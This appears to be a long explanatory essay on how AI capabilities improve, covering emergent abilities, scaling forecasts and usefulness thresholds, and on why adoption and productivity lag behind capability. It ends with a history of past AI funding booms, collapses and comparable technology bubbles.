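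Later research has accepted much, but not all, of this criticism. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that MMLU scores began to rise only once a model's prediction error had fallen below a certain level, even when the scoring gave credit for the probability the model assigned to the right answer. Berti and colleagues also doubt that counting wrong tokens is a good measure of arithmetic, since a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one token wrong but is off by 7,000.

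In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found evidence for parts of both positions. They trained hundreds of small transformers to add numbers, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the examples. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, those that could add longer numbers than they had seen in training and those that could not. The split remained when they used a continuous score. But above a minimum size, the share of successful runs rose gradually, so a developer who trains one model of each size could see a sudden jump even though the odds of success had changed only slightly.

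The researchers found a similar split in a real language model with half a billion weights, after replacing part of it with random weights and retraining it 80 times. Much of the split came from whether the model had learned to answer in the required multiple-choice format, a less impressive ability than the one the test is meant to measure. Nobody has repeated the experiment on frontier models, because training even one is so expensive.

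The broadest evidence favors gradual change. Berti and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Sun and Wang that covered 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones. It found no sharp transition on any of them. Combining many model families could blur jumps that happen at different sizes, so this result is better evidence about the field as a whole than about any one model. The way tasks were scored probably explains most of the jumps reported in 2022, but some models seem to gain an ability abruptly during training.

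### When only the exact answer counts

Even a jump that comes entirely from the scoring can matter to users. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei gives the example of asking ChatGPT for 15 + 23. The user wants 38, and 37 deserves no credit for being close. Wei and Schaeffer and colleagues can both be right, because Wei's argument is about how useful the model's outputs are rather than how they change.

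Wan and colleagues examined 219 failed runs on the 20-subtask chains, again leaving out the two sets that no model completed. In 77% of these failures, the agent made all the required changes correctly but then gave a wrong or incomplete final answer. Almost all of these failures came from two sets of tasks, so the percentage may not apply more widely. Partial credit would rate such runs as nearly perfect, even though a program that needed the final answer could not use it.

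Other work loses only some of its value when it contains an error. A draft report with one wrong figure is still useful if the reader can easily find and correct the mistake. How suddenly a system becomes useful therefore depends partly on how easy its work is to check.

### Sudden changes during training

Abrupt change also happens within a single training run. In grokking, or delayed generalization, a network gets nearly all its training examples right long before it can handle new ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses that the long delay, not the high final accuracy, defines grokking. The network may have memorized its examples at first and only later learned a rule that covers new cases.

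Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, studied when small networks shift from memorizing to generalizing as they learn modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. Across 384 configurations, doubling the training data made the networks generalize about four times sooner, while doubling their width made them generalize only 1.2 times sooner. *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) found a similar delay in language models with 35 to 130 million weights, for five points of grammar. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) found that a language model's generalization can keep improving after its training error has leveled off.

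Grokking has little direct bearing on progress across generations of models, because it happens within a single training run, whereas a trend across generations compares finished models. A large model also learns many skills, and if each appears at a different time, the average can still rise smoothly. Grokking could matter if one model's training ends just before a skill appears and an otherwise similar model's ends just after, since the two would then differ sharply on a test of that skill.

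### What can be forecast

A sharp rise in success need not be a surprise if the underlying error rate falls predictably. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, fitted benchmark scores with the formula

−log(score) = A / C^α

where C is training compute and A and α are constants for each benchmark. This has the same form as Schaeffer and colleagues' model of exact answers, with compute in place of model size. A longer answer simply makes A larger. On 12 benchmarks, the formula predicted the scores of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used to fit it, with an average error of 2 percentage points. But Krajewski and colleagues fitted it only to models that already scored at least five points above chance.

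OpenAI extrapolated much further for GPT-4, using models with a thousandth of its compute to predict its average performance on a set of short programming problems. Krajewski and colleagues note that although the average improved smoothly, some individual problems did not become steadily easier for larger models.

Performance on many benchmarks is less predictable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found only 18 on which performance improved smoothly and predictably as prediction error fell. On the others, performance was noisy, stayed flat, jumped suddenly or got worse. More flexible forecasting methods help somewhat. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used a neural network to forecast accuracy on 66 tasks, which cut the average forecasting error from 3.6% to 2.0%.

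Forecasting is hardest before an ability has begun to show. A system with 80% reliability per step succeeds on a 20-step task about 1.2% of the time. On a test of 100 such tasks, it has nearly a one-in-three chance of scoring zero, as a system with no ability would. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from AIME, a high-school mathematics contest. A standard curve fitted to the two smallest models in the Qwen2.5 family predicted that the 32-billion-weight model would score close to 100%, but it scored 12%.

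Their remedy is to add hints, such as part of a worked solution, until the small models score above zero. They then fit one curve to both model size and the amount of help, and use it to predict how a larger model will score without hints. For the same Qwen2.5 model, this reduced the prediction error from 88 points to 3. Across all the model families and benchmarks they report, the median error fell from 21 points to 4.3.

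The method requires worked solutions and a family of models trained in much the same way. It is also sensitive to luck in training. In one series of models, the average forecasting error was 3.3 points when most sizes had several training runs, but 10.2 points when each size had only its original run. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a single run can be a poor guide to what models of its size can do.

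All these methods predict a score for a given model or amount of compute. Predicting a date also requires knowing when someone will train such a model, how much algorithms will have improved by then, and whether developers will train for the task. A system that gets each step right 80% of the time would need its error rate to halve slightly more than four times to reach 80% success on a 20-step task. That takes 29 months if the error rate halves every seven months, but only 17 if it halves every four. If the task turns out to have 40 steps, the error rate must halve about one more time, which adds four to seven months.

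## When a system becomes worth using

Whether a success rate is high enough depends on what a success is worth and what a failure costs. Suppose a company is thinking of using AI to match invoices to orders. A correct match is worth $10, an error that nobody catches costs $40, and running the system and quickly checking its output costs $1. If p is the chance that a result is right after the quick check, the average net value of a task is

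10p − 40(1 − p) − 1 = 50p − 41

This is zero at p = 0.82, which is the company's usefulness threshold.

| Success rate | Net value per task |
|---|---|
| 50% | −$16.00 |
| 78% | −$2.00 |
| 82% | $0 |
| 90% | $4.00 |
| 95% | $6.50 |

An improvement from 78% to 90%, which may look like ordinary progress on a benchmark, turns a loss of $2 per invoice into a gain of $4. The company wouldn't use the system below 82%, so if it has 100,000 invoices a year, the value it gets rises from nothing to $400,000. At the 82% threshold, the company goes from handing over no invoices to handing over all of them, but the value rises gradually, and at 83% the company gains only 50 cents per invoice.

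The threshold also depends on the alternative. If a clerk already does the work at a net gain of $5 per invoice, the system has to net more than $5 per invoice, which requires a success rate above 92%.

METR's headline time horizons use a 50% success rate, at which this company would lose $16 per attempt. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists the gap between 50% reliability and the reliability that paid work requires as one reason benchmark results overstate usefulness.

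Better checking can make a system useful without any change to the model. Suppose that for another dollar per invoice, a person catches three-quarters of the remaining errors and throws those results away. The net value becomes 10p − 10(1 − p) − 2, or 20p − 12, and the threshold falls from 0.82 to 0.60. If software could do the same check for free, it would fall to 0.55. In general,

p* = (qE + k) / (V + qE)

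where p* is the threshold, V is the value of a success, E is the cost of an uncaught error, q is the share of errors that get past the extra check, and k is the cost of running and checking.

A lower running cost makes less difference here. Halving the original $1 cost lowers the threshold only from 0.82 to 0.81, because errors cost so much. When errors cost nothing, as when someone asks for ideas and ignores the bad ones, the formula reduces to k/V, and halving the cost halves the threshold. Price therefore matters most for tasks where mistakes cost little. Estimates of the savings from AI often leave out much of k. Margondai and colleagues point out that a widely repeated claim, that models do professional tasks about a hundred times more cheaply than people, is based only on the cost of running the model. It leaves out the work of specifying the task, checking the result and fitting it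 in with other work.

### From one task to the whole economy

Each task has its own threshold. Let C be the capability of the best available system, and let F(C) be the share of tasks whose threshold is at or below C. The share of tasks worth automating is then

U = F(C)

and it grows at the rate f(C) · dC/dt, where f(C) is the density of thresholds near the current level of capability. If C rises steadily, U surges only where many thresholds lie close together. The table follows 100 invented tasks while capability rises by 10 points a year.

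| Year | Capability | Tasks worth automating, thresholds evenly spread | Tasks worth automating, thresholds bunched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 6 | 60 | 60 | 80 |
| 8 | 80 | 80 | 95 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

In the last column, 60 of the 100 tasks become worth automating within two years, although capability never speeds up.

The roboticist Hans Moravec described the same idea in 1997 in a passage that *AI: The Great Flood* reprints. He imagined human abilities as a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memorization in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion and social interaction on the peaks. Improving computers were the water slowly flooding it. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) argued that AI tends to improve at the pace that researchers get faster hardware, so the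 water should rise fairly steadily. Robin Hanson has also compared automation to a rising tide, which changes little on a piece of land until the water reaches it. In this metaphor, F describes the shape of the land, and water rising at a constant speed covers a plain faster than a steep hillside.

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that AI success rates fall only slowly as tasks get longer. Experienced workers rated AI outputs on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from an official US list of what people do in their jobs. An output counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits. The success rate was about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that took people ten times as long. On tasks of about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to over 70% in the third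 quarter of 2025.

The usefulness of AI can surge even when its capability improves gradually. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually across most text-based work and that workers and governments have some time to adapt. They also estimate that the length of task on which models reach a given success rate doubles every 2.7 months. Nearly all of their tasks take people between six minutes and five days, a range of about ten doublings. If every task required the same success rate, the longest tasks would become worth automating only a little over two years after the shortest.

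Real thresholds are probably more spread out, because an error in a contract is far more serious than one in a newsletter. The models in the survey also received all the information they needed, which an employer would often have to collect first. Mertens and colleagues stress that they measured capability, not adoption.

### A dispute about missing value in 2022

In spring 2022, several months before ChatGPT came out, someone in an online discussion asked why deep learning had produced so little visible economic value. AlphaGo was six years old, and many impressive systems had followed it. Yet there were no widely available self-driving cars, no good tools for summarizing papers and books on demand or helping writers brainstorm, and no fundamentally better web search.

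Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, replied that the value was already there but hard to see. Smartphones used deep learning to recognize their owners' faces, transcribe speech, translate text and choose recommendations. Most of these uses improved existing products, so customers noticed a slightly better phone rather than a new kind of product.

Another participant accepted the examples of face recognition, transcription and translation but thought Gwern had exaggerated many of the others. Recommendation systems and traffic forecasts might use some deep learning without depending on it, and spam filters had worked well enough before deep learning. This participant had also heard from Google developers that an effort to design products around AI had failed because the models were so unreliable that they needed a conventional backup or could handle only minor features. The participant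 admitted that some of this was hearsay.

Gwern also cited the high returns on technology stocks, and argued that the world looks much as it would if deep learning had created great hidden value. This is weak evidence, because the world would look much the same if cloud computing and mobile phones had created most of the value.

Gwern's better argument was about thresholds. A system can improve quickly for years without anyone wanting to use it, because machine translation or speech recognition is not worth the trouble above a certain error rate. Cost can also delay adoption. Neural machine translation was already better than the older kind in the laboratory, but Google offered translation free to a huge number of users, so each sentence had to cost almost nothing. By Gwern's account, Google could not replace the old system until it had its own specialized chips, called TPUs. Gwern listed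 other causes of delay, including a shortage of graphics chips, too few people who knew how to apply deep learning, and companies' fear of bad publicity.

Summarizing and brainstorming tools reached the public within a year, which fits Gwern's view that models could already do more than people were using them for. But Gwern named no error rate at which any product would become widely used and suggested that delayed applications might arrive around 2025, so the exchange was more an explanation than a forecast.

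### Machine translation

Researchers showed in 2014 that neural networks could compete with established methods of translation, and Google began moving its translation service to them in autumn 2016. Its engineers ran the new system on TPUs and reported that it made about 60% fewer errors than the old one on several major language pairs. The formula shows why cheap chips could matter so much. If a free translation is worth 0.1 cents to Google and costs 0.2 cents to produce, even perfect accuracy would not justify offering it. If the cost falls to 0.02 cents and errors are harmless, a success rate of 20% is enough. These amounts are invented, but they illustrate how a fall in cost can make an improvement worth using years after researchers made it.

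But machine translation had passed the threshold for casual readers long before this, since hundreds of millions of people already used Google's older system. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu found that a new translation system on the shopping site eBay, introduced in 2014 and also based on the older methods, raised exports through the site by 10.9%. Users seem to have had different thresholds, from a reader who wanted the gist of an article, to a buyer choosing a product, to a lawyer who still needs a human translator. The neural systems probably made machine translation good enough for many new uses at once, but there are no public data on how many.

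### ChatGPT

ChatGPT spread much faster. According to a survey that Margondai and colleagues cite, 39.4% of American adults under 65 had used generative AI within two years of its release, nearly double the share who had adopted the personal computer three years after its introduction. The comparison is somewhat skewed in AI's favor, because an early personal computer cost well over a thousand dollars, while ChatGPT was free and ran on devices people already owned.

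A sudden gain in capability can't explain when ChatGPT took off. OpenAI said that the model behind it came from a series that had finished training in early 2022, and closely related models had been on sale to developers for months. Using those models required a developer account and some skill in writing prompts, while ChatGPT was a free web page with a text box. Price probably mattered a great deal, since half of users in the 2025 survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued a month of access at $3.40 or less.

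But a free chat page was not enough by itself. Meta had opened one to Americans in August 2022 for its chatbot BlenderBot 3, but it never attracted a mass audience, and its answers were noticeably worse than ChatGPT's. So free, easy access best explains why the surge came at the end of November 2022, and capability explains why it had not come with an earlier chatbot.

Capability and interface are also hard to separate. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to follow instructions and answer follow-up questions, which made it easier to use and raised the chance that an ordinary person's question got a good answer. In the formula, p rises for that person even if an expert could already have got the same answer from an earlier model. Nobody has tried to separate the two effects by offering the public models of different quality through the same free page.

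### Coding agents in 2025 and 2026

GitHub released the first widely used AI coding assistant, Copilot, in June 2022. It suggested the next few lines as a programmer typed, and the programmer could accept or reject each suggestion at a glance. Coding agents, which edit files and run tests on their own, became common only in 2025. This order fits the threshold argument, since a less reliable system can still be useful if people can check its output quickly.

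People can also adopt a tool before it helps them, so widespread use is poor evidence that the tool has passed its users' thresholds. Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* describes a METR trial in early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI on code they knew well, although they believed it had made them faster.

Use still grew quickly. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched for the traces that agents leave in projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, and estimated that 16% to 23% of projects had adopted agents. The paper's updated version puts adoption at 22% to 29% of 128,018 projects on February 21, 2026. In August 2026, Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counted 136.1 million public changes that carried an agent's name. By December 1, the count had reached 225.8 million,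 so about 40% of the total had appeared in roughly three months. The index mixes large and small units of work and misses agents that leave no trace, so it is a better guide to growth than to the amount of work done.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, combined GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which tool. Adoption of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose sharply around the release of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Adoption of OpenAI's Codex jumped in early June, when OpenAI gave the agent access to the internet and opened it to many more subscribers. Codex adoption then stayed roughly level through three new model releases. Programmers seem to have adopted Claude Code because of a better model and Codex because of better access.

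It is harder to tell why agents became more helpful over time. Demirer and colleagues followed programmers who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The tool's effect on their output held steady with Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and rose sharply after Opus 4.5 came out in November 2025. Early users of Copilot, whose model did not change in the months studied, showed no such rise. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute the rise more to better models than to practice.

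He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, found that programmers at one company produced more as they gained experience with AI. They could not separate this from the effect of better models, because each release came while use was already climbing steeply. A made-up release date in August 2025 appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The same problem weakens the inference from Opus 4.5, although the comparison with Copilot gives that inference some support.

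### Why output lags behind use

A useful tool may take years to raise an economy's output. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example, the electrification of factories, in 1990. Public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, and only about half around 1920. Many owners first replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power through the building. Larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because a factory could then arrange its machines in the order of the work. This rearrangement often required a new building, and owners had little reason to abandon an old one that still worked.

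Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call the resulting pattern in the statistics a productivity J-curve. Suppose a firm of 100 people moves ten of them from making products to redesigning how the firm works. Measured output per person falls by about 10%, because the statistics count the ten workers' pay as a cost but leave out the new methods they are creating. If those methods later raise output, measured productivity climbs above its old level. A fall in measured productivity can therefore be a sign of investment or a sign that the technology doesn't work.

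The company that He and colleagues studied shows some of this delay. In June 2025, its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that usually awaits review. Among the 802 developers studied, the average rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Output rose by only about 12% when a developer started using AI, and most of the gain came later. The study's main estimate is that AI made developers 1.46 times as productive by this measure at the April 2026 level of use.

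Two stricter methods gave much smaller increases of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and his colleagues think these methods wrongly attribute part of AI's effect to the calendar. The company was also unusually favorable to AI, with no limits on how much its developers could use it, so a typical company should expect a smaller increase.

The company's spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 per developer a month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or roughly $19 per pull request. That is small next to an engineer's pay, so checking the code was probably the tighter constraint. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI system reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The company reversed changes no more often than before, but some defects may not have been noticed yet.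 The changes were also larger, as they were elsewhere. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* reports that the median pull request at its client companies grew from 44 lines to 72 between July 2025 and June 2026.

Demirer and colleagues measured how much of the extra code reached users. They compared more than 100,000 developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The table shows output after adoption as a multiple of what it would have been without the tools.

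| Stage | Copilot's early suggestions | Suggestions and agents together |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 3.3× | 17.3× |
| Files changed | 1.5× | 3.9× |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 1.4× | 2.8× |
| Pull requests | 1.1× | 2.5× |
| Projects worked on | 1.1× | 1.5× |
| Releases | 1.1× | 1.3× |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Some of the rise in commits may have come from programmers who were about to get busy anyway. Adopting Docker, a tool without AI, was also followed by a lasting rise, but at 23% it is too small to account for most of the effect.

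Demirer and colleagues explain the falling numbers with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human work, such as reviewing and testing. If the earlier stage produces A times as much and people do no more work than before, the next stage produces

[0.75 · A^(−3) + 0.25]^(−1/3)

times as much. They chose the constants to fit the results for Copilot's early suggestions. When A is 3.3, the formula gives 1.54, close to the measured increase in files. When A is infinite, it gives only 1.59. After all five steps from code to releases, even unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9%. Agents did better than that, probably because they also help with the later stages. The model is highly simplified, but it shows how a tool can be very useful to a programmer and make little difference to what the programmer's customers receive.

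The pattern continues in app stores. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before agents spread to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings grew from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps were worse or people had no more attention to give them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

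### Whether a threshold can be known in advance

The formula U = F(C) can explain a surge in use only if we know something about F from evidence other than the surge. If capability and use have both risen over time, some function F always connects them exactly. An analyst can plot use against capability and conclude that many thresholds lie where the curve is steepest. Slow adoption would fit just as well, with thresholds that are more spread out.

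The threshold account makes two testable predictions. People should adopt AI earlier where errors do little harm or are easy to catch, and a lower price should bring in new users even if the model stays the same. The early success of code suggestions fits the first prediction, and ChatGPT is consistent with the second. One study also found that AI raised output by 44% in newer code but by only 12%, which was not statistically significant, in code from before 2022. The model was the same, so the difference came from the setting, but the study could not determine whether the code's age or its technology was responsible.

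A single user who knows the costs can predict when a system will become worth using. Mertens and colleagues estimate that failure rates on their tasks halve every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If the invoice system now succeeds 78% of the time and improves at that pace, it will reach the company's threshold of 82% in about eight to ten months. But if an uncaught error costs $80 instead of $40, the threshold is 90%, and reaching it will take two and a half to just over three years. A company that misjudges its error costs can be wrong by years even if it forecasts AI progress perfectly. Nobody has measured those costs across the economy.

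## Earlier booms and collapses in AI funding

AI had two funding surges before 2012. Neither fits well with the idea that usefulness draws money, which implies that large sums should reach AI only after customers have found systems worth using. The first surge began when there was almost nothing to sell. In the second, the success of a few useful systems led companies and governments to pay for many others that never became useful.

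### Government money from 1956 to the early 1970s

According to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the Rockefeller Foundation gave only $7,500 for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth that launched AI as a field. The US Air Force paid for nearly all of Logic Theorist, one of the first demonstrations of AI, a program that proved theorems from a famous work on logic.

Funding grew after 1962, when the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, renamed DARPA in 1972) opened an office for computing research. One ARPA project at MIT spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. ARPA reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, according to *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, a historian's column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*. Most of the money went to MIT and Stanford, without formal competition or any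 commitment to deliver specific results.

*What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) traced many of the enormous promises made about AI to their original sources. Herbert Simon, one of Logic Theorist's creators, wrote in 1960 that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do", though he expected people to keep an economic advantage in many jobs. ARPA funded AI for a narrower reason, since the head of its computing office thought it would improve military command systems. The research produced some valuable tools, such as the programming language Lisp, but few people outside the laboratories had any use for an AI program.

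Machine translation lost its funding first. In 1966, a US government advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text and none was likely to soon. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 then limited the Pentagon to funding research with a direct military purpose. Congress repealed it a year later, but the Pentagon kept the stricter policy. In Britain, the research council asked the mathematician James Lighthill for a report that would justify withdrawing money from a controversial laboratory in Edinburgh. After Lighthill delivered it in 1973, the government ended support for AI research at all but two universities.

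Historians disagree about whether American funding collapsed too. The National Research Council found that DARPA's payments to the leading laboratories hardly fell, although the agency began to demand more reports and more tangible results. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes a harsher change under George Heilmeier, who ran DARPA from 1975 to 1977. He kept the computing office's budget flat during high inflation and shifted its research from 60% basic and 40% applied to roughly the reverse.

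DARPA also ended a speech-recognition program that it had planned to fund at $3 million a year for five years. One of the resulting systems, Harpy, came close to the program's goals and may have exceeded them. But DARPA and the researchers had not agreed in advance on how to test the systems, and some managers judged the program a failure. When DARPA returned to speech recognition in 1984, it and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

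### The expert-systems boom

An expert system stores a specialist's knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate program applies the rules to each case. To build one, engineers interviewed experts, wrote rules, tested them on sample cases and corrected the rules that caused mistakes. The best-known example was XCON, which Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to turn customers' orders into workable computer configurations, and whose first version had 480 rules. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

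Companies and investors hoped to repeat this success. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) puts investment at around $1 billion in 1985. Governments also invested, mostly out of fear of Japan. In 1981 Japan had announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers, and its government spent a few hundred million dollars on it. Edward Feigenbaum, a pioneer of expert systems who co-founded three companies, campaigned for a large American response.

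That response included DARPA's Strategic Computing program, which spent an extra $1 billion on computer research between 1983 and 1993. DARPA promised Congress direct military applications, including a self-driving land vehicle. Total federal funding for AI research rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988.

The plan assumed that existing methods would work on a much larger scale once computers improved. Expert systems of the time had about 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 of them a second. DARPA wanted 30,000 rules running at 12,000 a second, and hired two start-ups, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to build general-purpose software for such systems. Both made progress on components but could not combine them into a working product. Senator adds that general-purpose tools sold badly because most of the cost of an expert system lay in collecting the knowledge, which an empty tool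 left to the customer.

Expert systems were also expensive to maintain. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its systems. Assuming each employee cost $100,000 a year, maintenance cost about $6 million a year, far less than the $40 million the systems saved. A company with the same staff but a tenth of the savings would have lost $2 million a year. DuPont's roughly 100 systems saved $10 million a year, or an average of $100,000 each, so one full-time specialist per system, at the same assumed cost, would have used up all the savings.

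The success rate at which a single task becomes worth automating is therefore only part of the usefulness threshold. If each of N uses a year yields a net value v, and upkeep costs M a year, the system is worthwhile only when

N · v > M

XCON met this condition because DEC sold large numbers of complicated computers. Investors who used XCON to judge what other companies could save were generalizing from an unusually favorable case. Expert systems were also unreliable outside the situations their rules covered, and often automated only a small part of a professional's job.

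Relational databases make a useful comparison because university researchers and start-ups brought them to market at about the same time. Ordinary companies could use databases without large teams of specialists, and Oracle became one of the world's most successful businesses.

The market for Lisp machines, expensive workstations designed to run AI software, collapsed because much cheaper general-purpose workstations came to run the same kinds of programs. Sun Microsystems and others were selling these to many more customers. Buyers could therefore stop buying Lisp machines even if they still wanted the software. Product revenue at Symbolics, the largest maker of Lisp machines, fell from $102 million in fiscal 1986 to $56 million two years later.

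| Boom | Trigger | Source of money | Revenue at the peak | Cause of collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early AI research, 1956 to early 1970s | Theorem proving and promises of general intelligence | US military; British government | Almost none | Missed promises, the Lighthill report, stricter defense rules |
| Expert systems, 1980s | Savings from XCON | Companies, investors, governments | Uncertain; billions for all AI by one estimate | Upkeep, unreliability, narrow uses |
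| Lisp machines, 1980s | Demand from AI developers | Investors, research buyers | $102 million at Symbolics | Cheaper general-purpose computers |
| Fifth Generation, 1980s to early 1990s | Plan for intelligent computers | Japanese government | None (research program) | Goals not reached |
| Strategic Computing, 1983 to 1993 | Fear of Japan and hopes for military AI | DARPA | None (research program) | Missed milestones, budget cuts, new priorities |

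The estimate of billions, which Muehlhauser quotes from a leading AI textbook, covers the whole industry in 1988, including robots, vision systems and hardware. An industry analyst of the time recalls in Software Memories' *AI memories* that the expert-systems business itself never grew very large. A 1997 review put the North American market for expert systems at roughly $250 million a year, or about 70% of all commercial AI. Either the industry had shrunk severely or the earlier estimate used a much broader definition.

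Some researchers foresaw the collapse. At a conference in 1984, Drew McDermott of Yale described a worst case in which the self-driving vehicle, the Fifth Generation project and every start-up failed, and researchers renamed their projects to avoid the term AI. He said some people called this the "AI Winter". DARPA abandoned the vehicle at the end of 1987, and much of the rest of his scenario followed. But federal funding for AI rose from $257 million in 1987 to $274 million in 1988, so the commercial slump began before government spending fell.

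### Whether research slowed when the money left

The funding cuts of the 1970s did not shrink the field. Membership of the main American association for AI researchers and enthusiasts rose from 1,241 in 1973 to about 3,500 in mid-1978, supposedly the worst years of the first AI winter. Membership measures interest rather than results, but its growth suggests that the cuts mostly affected a few elite laboratories.

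The second slump was deeper. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell from 1986 until about 1999 and did not fully recover until the early 2010s, according to Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms*. Attendance probably fell partly because salespeople and investors left. But research funding shrank too. The DARPA budget that paid for basic AI work fell from $35 million to $22 million a year between 1991 and 1996.

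Research continued to produce results despite the collapses in funding. Computer chess improved steadily throughout, and the number of AI-related patents issued each year in the United States grew from about 100 in 1985 to more than 900 in 1996, although looser rules on patenting algorithms contributed to the increase. Douglas and Verstyuk's coarse long-run data show no slump either.

Speech recognition shows why progress could continue through slumps in AI funding. IBM paid for research on it after DARPA withdrew in the 1970s, and by 1984 had a system with a 5,000-word vocabulary, but a mainframe needed a whole night to process each sentence. In 1997, Dragon Systems released a program that recognized continuous speech on a personal computer, with a vocabulary of 23,000 words. Computers had become vastly cheaper regardless of interest in AI, and Dragon had also received DARPA contracts through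 the slump.

Neural networks provide the best case that lost funding delayed progress. Money for them almost disappeared after a 1969 book by Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the simplest networks could not recognize certain patterns. Adding layers removes this limitation, but a practical way to train such networks did not become widely known until 1986. More money might have led to that discovery sooner, but it could not have supplied the computing power and data that large networks need. The lost funding may therefore have delayed useful products much less than it delayed the discovery.

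### Useful machine learning without a boom

As expert systems fell out of favor, machine learning spread, mostly as programs that estimated probabilities from large collections of data. IBM's speech group, led by Fred Jelinek, trained its models partly on 100 million words of legal documents from the company's antitrust cases. By about 1992, statistical methods had displaced handwritten rules in much of language processing. Bell Labs used neural networks to recognize handwritten digits, and from 1996 commercial machines used them to read checks.

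Spam filters show how simple a useful system could be. A typical filter of the early 2000s counted how often each word appeared in spam and in wanted mail. Suppose half of all messages are spam, "refinance" is 20 times as common in spam as in wanted mail, and "guaranteed" is 10 times as common. If the filter treats the words as independent, a message containing both has odds of 200 to 1 of being spam. If losing a wanted message is 100 times as bad as receiving an unwanted one, the filter should remove any message with odds above 100 to 1, including this one.

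Better predictions directly increased advertising revenue. A search engine that charges for each click can rank ads by the price offered times the probability of a click. An ad with an offer of $1 and a 2% chance of a click is worth 2 cents per showing, while one with an offer of 50 cents and a 5% chance is worth 2.5 cents. Google used machine learning to estimate these probabilities. Its revenue reached about $38 billion in 2011, nearly all of it from advertising, though there are no public figures for how much depended on machine learning.

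None of this set off an AI funding surge like that of the 1980s. The methods were components of search engines, banks' fraud checks and online shops, so they were easy to overlook, like the deep learning in later smartphones. Many researchers also preferred terms such as "machine learning" and "pattern recognition", because the AI winter had damaged the reputation of the term "AI". Investors put huge sums into internet companies in the late 1990s, mainly because they expected the web to grow, and some of those companies later funded machine learning.

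These cases weaken the claim that usefulness attracts investment. In the 1960s, a few demonstrations and ambitious promises were enough to secure generous funding. In the 1980s, real savings at DEC helped start the boom, but most buyers and investors were paying for usefulness they expected later. In the 2000s, machine learning became useful to hundreds of millions of people without a comparable surge in investment. Usefulness seems to better explain which investments last, since databases and search engines kept their customers after the excitement passed, while most expert-system companies did not.

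### Railways and the internet

The economist Carlota Perez argued in 2002 that investors often put money into major technologies before those technologies are broadly useful. In what she calls the installation period, financiers invest heavily in a new technology and its infrastructure, which usually leads to a bubble and a crash. In the deployment period that follows, businesses and governments adapt to the technology, and its benefits spread through the economy.

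British railways fit this account well. The length of line in use grew from about 2,200 miles in 1844 to about 6,000 in 1850, even though railway shares lost roughly two-thirds of their peak value. After the dot-com boom, the Nasdaq stock index fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, but cheap network capacity from the boom helped later internet companies grow. The expert-systems boom produced much less that was useful later, because Lisp machines soon became obsolete and rules written for one company were of little use to another.

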